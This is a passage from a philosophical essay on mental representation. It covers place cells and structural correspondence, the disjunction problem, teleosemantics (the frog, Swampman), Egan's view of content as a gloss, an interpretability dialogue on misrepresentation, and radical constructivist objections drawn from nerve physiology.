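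Suppose the cell for the rat's present location activates the cell for a nearby junction, which activates the cell for a place with food. This chain of activity follows a route, and it could occur before the rat has moved. If a later process chose a path based on such chains, the rat would be using the relation between cells as a guide to the relation between places. A strong connection between the cells for two places on either side of a wall would then make the rat try a route that doesn't exist. If an experiment changed the connections and produced the predicted wrong turns, that would be strong evidence that the rat uses the correspondence. Recordings showing that neighbouring places have connected cells would establish that the correspondence exists, but not that the rat uses it.

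Facchin accepts that changing these connections would change how the system turns inputs into outputs, so the condition about use seems to hold. He objects that the match is too poor. Place cells also respond to smells, touch, the timing of events and recognisable parts of an experience. A dot that stood for both Rome and Paris would be a defect in a map, but in the brain, cells that respond to several things are the norm. Facchin thinks a map can tolerate a few such defects but stops being a map when they are everywhere.

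This shows that there is no isomorphism between single cells and single places, but it is weaker evidence against a partial correspondence. A cell that responds to both a place and a smell may not indicate which is present, though the pattern across many cells could. The cell's connections could also still guide the rat's choice of path even though the cell responds to a smell. Place cells are therefore a good candidate for Shea's condition, and showing that they meet it requires evidence about what later processes do with the connections.

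### Can anyone observe such structures in the brain?

Facchin argues more broadly that philosophers who want to explain thinking by describing mechanisms in the brain must give up either mechanisms or representations. Structural representations appeal to these philosophers because the vehicle's structure both determines its content and has effects, much as a key's shape determines which lock it opens. But the parts of a mechanism must be concrete things that researchers can observe and manipulate, and Facchin argues that nobody has observed a neural vehicle of this kind.

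On one account, a representation needs a vehicle whose parts match parts of the target one-to-one, and one relation among the vehicle's parts must correspond to one relation among the target's. The match must guide action, be able to do so when the target is not affecting the vehicle, and allow the system to detect errors. A single neuron's response does not meet these requirements because it has no obvious division into parts that stand for parts of anything. Neuroscientists don't claim, for instance, that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a bar.

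The brain's visible maps look like more promising examples of shared structure, but nothing suggests that later processes use their layout. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and a strip of cortex devoted to touch is laid out roughly like the body. Facchin cites an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who connected infrared sensors to the touch cortex of rats. In some rats, the connections matched the layout of the body, so that a sensor facing forwards went to the area for the head. In others, they did not. The rats with matching connections learned faster, but all of them eventually did the task well. Facchin admits that the experiment changed which sensors fed which cells as well as the layout. The brain's maps may simply save wiring or energy.

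Researchers also find structure by comparing many responses. In representational similarity analysis, they measure the brain's response to each of a series of pictures, calculate how different each pair of responses is, and compare the results with people's judgments of how different the pictured things are. The two patterns often match. Facchin objects that the match holds between the whole range of possible responses and a whole range of things. A group of neurons can't produce all its responses at once, so the brain never contains a single object with that structure.

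Facchin's argument seems right about the researchers' table of differences, which is not in the head. But it doesn't follow that relations between successive states are mere abstractions. A thermometer shows one height at a time, but 30 °C is still physically higher on the scale than 20 °C, and a device that stored the earlier reading could respond to the difference. For this reason, Shea and Swoyer allow a structural representation to consist of several states. Facchin's argument does show that they need to explain how the states are compared, because if nothing in the brain responds to the similarity between two patterns, the similarity is useful only to the researcher.

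Isaac would reject Facchin's starting point. He regards exact isomorphism as an idealisation that holds between a mathematical model of the vehicle and one of the target. Neither a brain nor a landscape comes divided into elements and relations, and people can model each in more than one way. Isaac treats a scientist's claim that a mental image is isomorphic to an object as a guide to research. The scientist then has to find the elements, the relations and the mechanism that connects them, but can do so in any order. For example, Roger Shepard found that the time people need to judge whether two pictures show the same object increases in proportion to the angle between the two views. He did not need to know what mental images consist of to establish this.

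This is a convincing description of how research proceeds. But Isaac uses "isomorphism" broadly enough to include many-to-one mappings, such as photographs in perspective, which mathematicians would not call isomorphisms. A reader who takes the word in its mathematical sense will expect a much closer match than the scientist has found, so "structural correspondence" is a safer term.

### A kind of representation

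Maley proposes that structural representations are just analogue representations, in which a quantity in the vehicle increases or decreases with the quantity it represents. In a thermometer, the height of the liquid rises with the temperature. A black-and-white photograph does this in more dimensions, since positions in the picture preserve positions in the scene and shades of grey preserve amounts of light. The proposal excludes Newman's made-up relations, because a relation such as "outranks" is not a physical quantity.

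It also covers very simple devices. If a thermometer counts, so does a neuron that fires faster as a light gets brighter, and structure will not separate maps from the relays that Ramsey wanted to exclude. Maley can accept this because he takes it as given that something is a representation and asks only which type it is. Artiga doubts that structure can explain what makes something a representation. Definitions loose enough to cover all the favoured cases also cover detectors, while stricter ones add conditions, such as a rich structure or use in the target's absence, that may provide the real explanation.

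The word "represents" does not imply isomorphism or any weaker structural correspondence. An arbitrary code can represent things if a system uses it properly, and a neuron can represent a face without having a part for the nose. Researchers do claim a correspondence when they say that a system has a map or a model of something. They should then be able to name the relation among the system's states, the relation in the world that it matches, and the later process that depends on the match. Even so, a robot that finds the distances between towns on a road by subtracting stored values would get the same numbers for towns on any other road with the same spacing, so its calculations alone do not determine which towns they are about.

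## Must a representation refer to something outside the system?

A mental state can be about something that is not in the person's surroundings. A child can hope to meet a unicorn, although there are no unicorns. A patient with a fever may see a spider on a bare wall. Someone working out seven times eight is thinking about numbers, which are not objects in the room. Hunger, if it represents anything, represents the state of the hungry person's own body.

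The unicorn and the spider don't exist. Numbers may exist, but they have no location and cannot affect anyone. Hunger refers to a shortage of food, which is outside the brain but inside the organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* also discusses thoughts that refer to themselves, such as "This thought is realized in brain tissue". A representation can therefore have content without referring to anything outside the system, or even to anything that exists.

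Franz Brentano (1838–1917) described mental states as directed on objects that they present to the mind. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, a technical term with no special connection to intending. One argument that intentionality cannot be a physical relation is that physical relations require both things to exist. The sun can shine on a garden only if both exist, but Billy can love Santa even though Santa does not exist. People often credit Brentano with this argument, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* suggests that it may be Roderick Chisholm's, from 1957. Brentano's student Kazimierz Twardowski distinguished the content of a mental act from its object. Alexius Meinong adopted the distinction and concluded that every mental state has an object, if necessary a nonexistent one. One can keep the distinction without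 accepting nonexistent objects by saying that a thought of a unicorn has a content but no object.

The logician Gottlob Frege made a similar distinction for language in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense, the way each expression picks Venus out, so people had to discover that they are the same. An expression can also have a sense but no reference. Frege's example was "the least rapidly convergent series", since for any convergent series there is another that converges more slowly. A speaker may also not know what an expression refers to, as when "whatever is in your suitcase" refers to a grey sock.

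A common explanation of how people can think about unicorns is that they combine representations that do refer, such as those of horses and horns. On this view, a particular representation needs no referent, but the simplest ones do, because the others get their content from them. Colour makes this doubtful, because the representation of red does not seem to be composed of anything simpler, and some philosophers think that nothing in the world has the colours that things appear to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories summarises Mendelovici's argument that a theory of content should at least allow for such cases, because otherwise one could prove that colours exist just by reflecting on what "represents" means.

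### Causes and the disjunction problem

If the simplest representations get their content from the world, causation is an obvious way for them to get it. Dennis Stampe, who helped to start the modern discussion in 1977, pointed out that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Causes would also explain why the delivery robot's states represent towns and not rooms. On the crudest causal theory, a type of state represents whatever causes it.

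Suppose that a pattern of brain activity, C, occurs when a person sees a cow. According to the theory, C means "cow" because cows cause it. Then one dark night a horse in a field causes C. We want to say that the person has mistaken the horse for a cow. But the horse did cause C, so by the same reasoning C also represents horses seen in the dark. Its content is "cow or horse on a dark night", and since the animal in the field is one of these, the person has made no mistake. Any other apparent mistake would expand C's content in the same way, so the theory makes error impossible. This is the disjunction problem, which also arose for the face cell. Jerry Fodor named it after the logician's word for an "or" statement.

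The problem also arises without error. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is sometimes named 'Bessie'?" may think of a cow, in which case the question causes C without being mistaken for a cow. A cow also causes C through a chain of other causes, including the light from the cow and the pattern on the retina. The theory has to explain why C represents the cow and not the retinal pattern. Philosophers call this the distality problem, and Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call the task of solving both problems together "the hard problem" for theories that rely only on probabilities and causes.

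One remedy is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Fodor objected that C might then mean "cow in good light", or mean "cow" in good light and "cow or horse" in bad. Light from the cow also reaches the retina in normal conditions, so the distality problem remains. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that C gets its content while the person is learning, when a teacher makes sure that only cows cause it. But if a horse had appeared on a dark night during the lessons, it would have caused C too. The teacher meant the pupil to learn "cow", but that intention already has content, which the theory is supposed to explain.

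Fodor's own solution is that C means "cow" because the link from horses to C depends on the link from cows to C, and not the reverse. If cows could no longer cause C, horses would no longer cause it either, since they do so only by looking like cows. But if people became better at recognising horses in the dark, cows would still cause C. Critics ask why one link should depend on the other. C is a physical event, and a large shape in the dark could presumably trigger it whether or not cows do. The natural explanation for the dependence is that people take the shape for a cow, but this assumes that C already means "cow". An electrode could cause C even if cows could not.

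On Robert Rupert's theory, which covers only natural kinds such as animal species, a state represents the kind with the highest success rate, meaning the share of encounters in which that kind causes the state. In the encyclopedia's example, one kind causes a state in four of six encounters, a second in all three, and a third in one of four. The state represents the second kind, although the first has caused it more often. On this theory, C does not represent horses, because they cause it only in the dark. But a child who has rarely seen a pig may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing one, and the child's state would then represent the question.

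### Functions and malfunctions

All these theories try to get a standard of correctness from causes alone. Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in 1984 and Dretske later adopted, gets it from biological function. The heart circulates blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the circulation helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. The heart's function is therefore to circulate blood, even when it has stopped. Similarly, a state can have the function of representing cows and still occur when only a horse is present, in which case it has malfunctioned.

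Dretske defined indication strictly: a state R indicates a condition C if, given R and certain background conditions, the probability of C is 1. His doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would not if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them. A state cannot indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so Dretske accounted for error by defining representation as having the function of indicating. Roughly, R represents C if evolution or learning recruited R to cause some movement because R indicated C. After that, R can occur without C and be wrong. Fodor doubted that the conditions for recruitment are often met, since a single occurrence of R without C during recruitment would mean that R never strictly indicated C.

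Millikan instead explains content through the representation's consumer, which may be another animal. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped them only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. In general, the content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to bring the benefit that explains its survival. Most splashes could be false alarms, as long as enough were correct to make diving worthwhile. When a beaver slaps its tail when there is no danger, the splash still means danger, even though it has no danger to refer to.

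### What does the frog represent?

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes, and in a pond this is usually a fly. Fodor argued that natural selection could not settle whether the frog's visual state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing", because the two went together wherever frogs evolved. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping also go together, but hearts were selected for pumping because only the pumping helped animals survive.

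The reply works for the heart but not obviously for the frog, because the frog's ancestors got food by detecting small dark things, so both candidates contributed to their success. Karen Neander compares the frog's case to that of a gene in antelopes that changes the shape of their haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelopes graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer. Each effect helped to spread the gene, so there is no obvious reason to call just one of them its function.

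Millikan holds that the state that makes a frog snap means "frog food", because snapping fed the frog only when there was food in front of it. Neander holds that it means "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value and so evolution can't have favoured it for doing so. If a frog snaps at a dark bead flying past, its state is wrong according to Millikan and right according to Neander. Neander's account still allows for error, since a frog with damage to its thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own leg.

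Paul Pietroski made up a story to show why Millikan's answer is odd. In it, creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, and argues that a state can represent a property that doesn't cause it. For instance, a tortoise's state can represent that something is nutritious, even though the tortoise can't see that it is.

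*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a general view that nobody has solved the frog problem, but offers a solution. Papineau and Daniel Dennett think the content of such a simple creature's state may just be indeterminate. Indeterminacy is easy to accept for the frog, because the two descriptions of its state answer different questions. Neander's fits an account of how the frog's vision works, and Millikan's explains why snapping keeps the frog alive. Indeterminacy is harder to accept for people, who can tell wanting food from wanting something that looks like food.

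### Swampman and the accidental map

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact copy of him. Swampman walks to Davidson's house and talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing wrong. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so according to teleosemantics nothing in his head has a function or content. The theory implies that he has no beliefs about philosophy and doesn't even see the house as a house, which most people find hard to believe.

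Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman don't show what representation is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, even if everyone called it that. Likewise, if representation depends on history, Swampman only appears to have representations. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" doesn't move. People would be tempted to call the gauge broken, even though nobody designed it to measure anything.

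Cao points out that historical theories also fit poorly with scientific practice. Neuroscientists posit representations based on how a brain works now, and a researcher who records from a face cell doesn't first investigate what such cells did for the animal's ancestors. A defender of teleosemantics can answer that every laboratory animal has a history, so researchers can take it for granted. This is fair, but it means that most of their evidence is about how the brain works now, when on this theory it is a state's history that makes it a representation.

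There is a similar dispute about maps. Suppose spilled ink dries into a perfect street map of London. On one view, the stain represents nothing, just as a cloud that looks like a face is not a portrait, because a map represents a city only if someone meant it to. Likewise, someone giving directions can use a fist to stand for a petrol station, and it does so even if the listener misunderstands. On the opposing view, an ordinary map matches the city, comes from a process that tends to produce such a match, and can be used to find the way. The ink stain lacks only the right kind of origin, and arguing about whether it "really" represents London is as pointless as arguing about whether viruses are really alive.

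Intentions may explain what a map represents, but they cannot explain how brains represent. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, makes the point about words. "Cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think about cats, but the same explanation does not work for why those thoughts are about cats. Intentions are also about things, so they need explaining too. If the origin of a brain state matters to its content, the origin has to be something like natural selection or learning, which does not depend on anyone's intentions.

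### Functions from learning and survival

Shea keeps the link between content and function but allows functions to arise more quickly. On his account, a system has a "task function" when it robustly produces some outcome and a stabilising process helps to explain why it does so. "Robustly" means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. For example, if a person is reaching for a target and experimenters secretly move it while the person's eyes are moving, the hand still arrives at the right place.

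Natural selection is one stabilising process, and learning from feedback is another. People who put on goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left at first reach almost 15 degrees to the wrong side, but after a number of attempts they hit the target again. They now move as they do because such movements succeeded, and no ancestor ever wore the goggles. Shea also includes behaviour that keeps an individual organism alive. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Part of the reason why it is still there to tumble is that it tumbled before. (Shea restricts this to organisms. Otherwise a small stone that stays put on a river bed because it holds a larger stone in place above it would have a function too.)

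On Shea's account, a state's content depends on the correlations or structural correspondences that explain how the system performs its task. Whether the state represents correctly explains why the system succeeds or fails. If a rat's place cells misrepresent where it is, for example, the rat will set off in the wrong direction and miss its food. Shea applies the account to the simpler states that cognitive scientists study and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious experience, so it isn't meant to explain thoughts of unicorns.

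This makes Swampman less of a problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that on Shea's account, Swampman has no settled contents when he appears but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. They see the same possibility for artificial networks, which have no evolutionary history but are trained, and Shea thinks accounts of this kind apply equally to them.

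The most vulnerable part of Shea's account is its inclusion of survival. According to *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions*, selection and learning set a standard by which behaviour can fail because they favour some outcomes over others for their consequences. An organism's mere continuation doesn't do this, so it sets no such standard. If this is right, Shea would have to trace the bacterium's function to its ancestors, but could leave the rest of the account much as it is. Egan raises the deeper objection that Shea gets determinate contents only by relying on pragmatic considerations, meaning what is useful to the people giving the explanation.

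### Content as a gloss

Egan doesn't regard this as a failure, because she thinks cognitive science does not strictly need representational content to explain anything. The theory proper specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. Theorists add descriptions in terms of edges, faces or cows as a gloss, to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to understand.

The edge-detecting unit described earlier computes max(0, a − b) from the values of two neighbouring pixels. Someone could connect the same unit to a microphone, so that a and b were the loudness of a sound at two successive moments. It would compute the same function and give a large number whenever a sound suddenly faded. On Egan's view, the theory of the unit is the same in both cases, and only the gloss changes. The unit doesn't need a referent in the world to compute its function. The disjunction problem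 also becomes much less troubling, since theorists can choose "cow" over "cow or horse on a dark night" simply because it suits their purpose.

The main objection is that the mathematics doesn't explain why the computation is useful. Subtracting pixel values helps a robot avoid walls only because such differences tend to occur at the edges of objects. Shea similarly argues that we can't understand why a pattern of brain activity produces a particular behaviour without relating it to things in the animal's surroundings. Egan can agree that the correlation with edges is real and belongs in the explanation, but still deny that it gives content to the unit that does the subtraction. They disagree about whether the unit can be wrong about an edge or only does arithmetic that sometimes doesn't help.

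Another difficulty for Egan's view is that the mathematical function may also depend on interpretation. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does. If the theorist can choose between these, the mathematics would be as much a gloss as the talk of edges. If something about the circuit's use settles the choice, something about the unit's use might also settle what the unit represents.

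### A place among other states

Functional role theories hold that a state's content consists in how it interacts with other states. A state means "dog" partly because a person forms it when they see something brown and furry, and partly because it leads to the thought that the thing might bite. The idea works best for logic. A state plays the role of "and" if the system moves from "A and B" to A and to B, and from A together with B to "A and B". There is no object called "and" for it to refer to. The same approach may suit numbers, and many causal theorists are willing to accept a theory of this sort for mathematics and logic.

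The view that a concept's content depends on the inferences it supports works less well for the concept of a dog. Someone who learns that chocolate poisons dogs can draw new inferences about both. If every inference contributes to content, this changes the person's concepts of dog and chocolate, and through them, slightly, every other concept, so two people would almost never think the same thought. One could count only a few essential inferences as contributing to content, but Shea observes that, except perhaps for logical words, it has proved difficult to find a set that most users of a concept share and that also distinguishes it from other concepts.

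Even a fixed set of inferences may fit more than one subject, as the delivery robot's subtractions fit both towns and rooms. A defender can expand a state's role to include its causes and the actions it leads to. This would distinguish towns from rooms, but horses on dark nights also cause the cow state, so they become part of its role and the disjunction problem returns.

### Where could a standard of error come from?

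*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies the disjunction problem to interpretability. In their example, a network has a pattern of activations for horses, and a picture of a cow at night also sets it off. The pattern might mean only "horse" and misrepresent the cow, but a researcher who looks only for correlations will conclude that it has two meanings.

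Petersen argues that calling a representation wrong requires a standard, which correlations don't provide. For an image classifier, the standard comes from the people who want correct labels, and a false sentence in Wikipedia counts as false only because of the people who read it. A language model that produces the sentence "the earth is flat" may be doing well by the standard of its training, which rewards predicting the next word. Whether its states refer to the earth at all is a separate question. Petersen and Wentworth follow Millikan in suggesting that researchers look at what training optimised a pattern of activations for, as well as what it does now. Wentworth adds that this may not be the right approach, but that it at least addresses the problem.

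Several commenters doubted that training could supply the standard. One suggested that a network could recognise objects well with components that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", given enough of them in the right arrangement. Training would then not have optimised any single component to detect horses. Another commenter argued that if none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution could not have penalised a horse detector in the brain for responding to one. This commenter proposed looking at future selection instead, such as whether the response would change after a friend pointed out the animal's horns.

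A different reply was that prediction provides the standard for whether a representation is correct. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when they shine a torch on it, and they are wrong. If they had thought brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, their state might have meant "horse or cow at night", and it would have been correct. This standard needs neither an evolutionary history nor an outside interpreter, so it would apply to Swampman as soon as he expected anything. It also covers the difference between a star and a comet, which has probably never mattered to anyone's survival. It helps with things that don't exist, too. Another commenter remarked that a person who believes Santa Claus is green and furry and hates fun will make bad predictions about what other people say about Santa.

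But a prediction is itself a representation, so the torch can refute the expectation of a horse only if the expectation is already about horses and not about horses or cows. A system can avoid this problem by predicting only its own next input, since it can compare the number it predicted with the number it received. But a mismatch shows only that the input was not as predicted. It is an error about the cow only if something else connects the input with the cow, and the causal and teleosemantic theories were trying to explain that connection. One commenter was prepared to do without it, and tentatively suggested that people have no beliefs directly about the real world, only about how past and present observations bear on future ones. Wentworth called this much closer to his own view, and said that he and Petersen occasionally argue about it. The suggestion is also close to radical constructivism,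 whose supporters deny that anyone could know that a representation refers to a world beyond experience.

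## Why do radical constructivists reject the word?

Ernst von Glasersfeld (1917–2010) introduced radical constructivism, a theory of knowledge, in 1974. He built on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how infants come to believe that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them. According to the theory, people construct knowledge to organise their experience, and they cannot claim that this knowledge depicts a world beyond experience.

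Constructivists do not deny that a world exists outside experience. In *Knowing without Metaphysics* (1991), von Glasersfeld answers the complaint that a constructivist must think there is no book on the table. He says that recognising a book means finding something in one's experience that fits one's concept of a book, and that his theory concerns what people can know, not what exists. He calls constructivism "trivial" when its supporters treat other people's knowledge as a construction but never doubt that their own is objective.

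Constructivists object to the word "representation" because it seems to imply a picture of the world beyond experience. Their arguments lead to different conclusions: those about language and comparison would show that people shouldn't claim to know that mental states represent the world, while those about nerve signals and feedback in the brain would show that brain states don't represent it.

### A translator's choice

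As von Glasersfeld argues in *Piaget's Legacy* (1999), the trouble began with English translations of Immanuel Kant. His argument has four steps:

1. Kant's word *Vorstellung* covers things that happen spontaneously in someone's head and need no original.
2. The English word "representation" inevitably suggests an original, as "copy" and "replica" do.
3. Translators used "representation" for *Vorstellung* anyway, and psychologists took over the English word.
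4. Psychologists who use it therefore bring in an original that Kant's term did not involve.

He finds it ironic that German-speaking cognitive scientists now translate the English word back as *Repräsentation*, and would rather say "presentation".

The history is doubtful, because Kant himself gives the Latin *repraesentatio* as the equivalent of *Vorstellung* when he classifies mental states in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. The translators who chose "representation" were following his gloss. It is also doubtful that the English word always suggests an original. In one of von Glasersfeld's examples, a flash of light and a rumbling noise represent a thunderstorm in a play, and they need not copy any particular storm.

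Von Glasersfeld could reply that the audience has experienced storms, and that the stage effects call these to mind. On his account, an ordinary representation has its original in somebody's experience. But then the word doesn't imply an original beyond experience. Psychologists deliberately add that implication when they use the word for states that correspond to the outside world. Von Glasersfeld quotes Jerry Fodor on "mental states that represent states of the world", and nothing suggests that a translation misled Fodor. Whether Fodor was wrong depends on whether anyone can know of such a correspondence. Von Glasersfeld seems to agree. He adds that it makes no difference whether "represent" means "depict" or "stand for", because nobody could check either relation.

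### Can anyone compare experience with the world?

Ancient sceptics already had this argument. Sextus Empiricus asked whether an apple that looks yellow and tastes sweet really has these properties, and whether it has others that human senses miss. According to von Glasersfeld, in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, the question has no answer, because people can check a perception of the apple only against other perceptions and never against the apple as it was before anyone perceived it. In general terms:

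1. To know that a mental state matches something in the world, one would have to compare it with that thing as it is apart from experience.
2. People can compare experiences only with other experiences.
3. So nobody can know that a mental state matches anything in the world.
4. So it is a mistake to say that mental states represent the world.

A mental state could match the world even if nobody can know that it does. Suppose someone guesses how many coins are in a jar, and a fire melts them before anybody counts. The guess was still right or wrong, though nobody can ever check it. The constructivist argument also treats representing as matching, but a wrong map still represents its city. So doubts about whether a mental state matches the world don't settle whether it represents the world. A constructivist can answer that anyone who says what a mental state is about, even an inaccurate one,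 already claims to know of something beyond experience.

A more practical objection is that someone else can make the comparison. A researcher who records from a rat's place cells can also see where the rat is, and so can notice when the cells for one corner fire in another. In *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self*, von Glasersfeld accepts that an observer may distinguish an organism from its environment, but says the organism cannot make that distinction about itself because it has only its own experience. He describes a simple learning machine with a sensor, a target value and a few possible actions. When the sensor's signal differs from the target, the machine tries actions at random until one removes the difference, then stores that action for next time. It learns without any knowledge of its surroundings, and von Glasersfeld sees no reasonable way for it to acquire any.

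The machine is a good example of learning without a picture of the world, but a less good example of a system cut off from the world. If it has learned to switch on a heater whenever its signal is too low, the stored link between signal and heater works because the heater warms the room, and an engineer could learn something about the room by examining that link. The link therefore carries information about the room in the weak sense, although nothing in the machine uses it as a guide to the room.

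The constructivist can reply that the observer is in the same position as the rat. The rat, its brain cells and the corner are all items in the researcher's experience, so the researcher has only compared some experiences with others. *Knowing without Metaphysics* quotes the biologist Humberto Maturana, who says observers have no basis for claims about objects "as if they existed independently" of what the observers do. This reply is consistent, but it gives cognitive scientists most of what they want. A researcher who says that a cell represents a corner is relating two things that can be examined, and doesn't have to add that the corner exists apart from all experience. If every scientific statement is about experience, that is no more a problem for statements about representation than for statements about nerves or books.

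In *Shaky Constructions* (1997), Wallin finds a further problem with this appeal to the observer. Constructivists like to compare the individual to a captain who gets through an uncharted channel on a stormy night and knows only that this course worked. But the writer telling the story adds that the channel may have had shorter and safer passages, which the captain could not know. If constructivists know such things about other people's situations, they know something about a world independent of those people. If they are describing only their own experience, they haven't shown what anyone else can or cannot know. Wallin concludes that a coherent constructivist must either describe a single life from the inside or assume that theorist and subjects share a world.

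The argument also resembles one that the philosopher David Stove attacked in 1991. George Berkeley had argued that nobody can conceive of a tree outside every mind, because whoever conceives of it has it in mind. Stove objected that it is a truism that nobody can think of a tree without thinking of it, and it doesn't follow that nobody can think of a tree that exists whether or not anyone thinks of it. He found the same mistake in the argument that we cannot know things as they are because we can know them only through our own ways of knowing.

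Whether von Glasersfeld makes this mistake depends on what he means by saying that people compare only experiences. If he means that people can compare only things they have experienced, the claim is trivially true, and apples are among those things. If he means that people compare only mental things and never apples, the claim needs support. Suchting (1992), in *Constructivism Deconstructed*, a philosopher's long attack on von Glasersfeld, rejects this second claim, arguing that people ordinarily have experience *of* something, such as an apple, and that the experience is how they know about the apple rather than what they know about. Von Glasersfeld's best support is that an object never looks quite the same twice, since its apparent size, shape and colour vary with distance, angle and light, so the perceiver has to work out what stays constant. This is true, but working it out could be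 how people get to know about the apple.

### Do nerves carry only "how much"?

If something about nerves prevented the character of a stimulus from reaching the brain, constructivists would not need to rely on the word "experience". The physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster thought he had found such a thing. Von Foerster (1973), in *On Constructing a Reality*, calls it the principle of undifferentiated encoding. Von Glasersfeld uses it against representation as follows:

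1. Signals from all the sense organs are of the same kind, and vary only in quantity, such as the number of electrical pulses per second.
2. So they indicate how strongly something has stimulated the sense organ, but not what it was.
3. The brain gets nothing from the senses except these signals.
4. So the brain itself computes the difference between seeing and hearing, and all the patterns and images that people perceive. There is no evidence that these represent anything that was there beforehand.

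A light-sensitive cell in the retina illustrates the first two steps. It absorbs light, and cells further along fire at a rate that depends on the light's intensity, but one can't tell from the rate alone that light was the cause.

Von Foerster adds demonstrations in which people see or hear something other than what is there. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. If you close your left eye, look at a mark with your right and hold the page at the proper distance, a black dot beside the mark vanishes and you see blank paper in its place. About 200 people also listened to a recording that repeated the word "cogitate". After a minute or two they began to hear other words, and together they reported 758, including "marmalade" and "count to ten". These demonstrations show that the brain contributes to perception, but they impress us only because we know that the dot is still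 on the page and the word on the tape hasn't changed.

The weak point of the argument is the step from single signals to the whole brain. Suppose a fibre from the eye and a fibre from the ear can each fire at 50 pulses per second. The pulses are alike, but the brain receives the pair (50, 0) after a flash and (0, 50) after a bang. Neuroscientists call a fibre whose identity carries information in this way a labelled line. Von Foerster half concedes this when he says that the signal encodes how much "at this point on my body", because a point in the eye and a point in the ear respond to different things. Johannes Müller, the nineteenth-century physiologist whom von Glasersfeld credits with the discovery, is best known for the law that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is active.

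Comparing fibres can reveal more than which sense organ is active. Suppose one type of colour-sensitive cell absorbs 80 percent of a green light and 40 percent of a red one, and a second type absorbs 40 percent of the green and 80 percent of the red. From 100 units of green light, the two cells absorb 80 and 40 units, and from 200 units of red light, they absorb 80 and 160. The first cell absorbs the same amount in both cases, but the two cells' amounts together distinguish the lights. Similarly, a digital photograph can show a dog even though none of its individual zeros and ones has anything to do with a dog.

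The retina in von Foerster's own diagram works much like the edge-detecting unit described earlier. Each receptor excites the cell directly below it twice and inhibits each of that cell's two neighbours once, so the effects cancel out under even light and only a cell at the edge of a shadow fires. The cell receives only quantities, yet it responds to an edge. Von Foerster would correctly say that the network has computed the edge, but the edge is also in the light, so the network did not invent it.

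In an experiment published in 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur operated on newborn ferrets so that, on one side of the brain, fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that leads to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain for hearing. The ferrets learned to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and to another after a light shown to the normal side of the brain. When the researchers then showed lights that only the rerouted fibres could detect, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights. Earlier experiments had found cells in the rerouted auditory cortex that preferred lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

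This counts against a simple version of the labelled line, in which whatever arrives at the auditory cortex counts as sound. It is worse for the claim that signals carry only "how much". Signals from an eye have a characteristic pattern, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to be similar and edges move across the retina in an orderly way. The developing cortex evidently adapted to this pattern. A constructivist may welcome the experiment as proof that brains organise themselves, but these brains organised themselves to suit the input. (The experiment doesn't reveal what the lights were like for the ferrets.)

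The constructivist can still object that a fibre has a label only for a scientist who can see what is at both ends. The brain can't see either end, but it doesn't need to if its connections treat signals from different fibres differently. When activity in fibres from the left ear makes an animal turn left, and this usually turns it toward the sound, the animal benefits from the fibres' connection to that ear without knowing anything about fibres.

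Using physiology to show that we cannot know the causes of our sensations is also odd, because the argument starts by naming those causes. Von Foerster even says that "out there" there is no light or colour, only electromagnetic waves. Von Glasersfeld more carefully allows that sensory signals have causes and denies only that we can know them. He presents the finding about nerves as incompatible with scientists' own beliefs about correspondence, which is a fair way to argue even if he doesn't share those beliefs. But the physiology doesn't conflict with the idea that brain states carry information about the world, so this argument fails.

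### Is the brain a closed system?

The Chilean biologists Maturana and Francisco Varela described the nervous system as operationally closed, meaning that each state of neural activity arises from other such states and leads to further ones. Von Foerster's figures make the idea attractive. He counts about a hundred million sensory receptors and ten thousand billion synapses, the junctions where nerve cells affect one another, and concludes that we are 100,000 times more receptive to changes inside the nervous system than to changes outside it.

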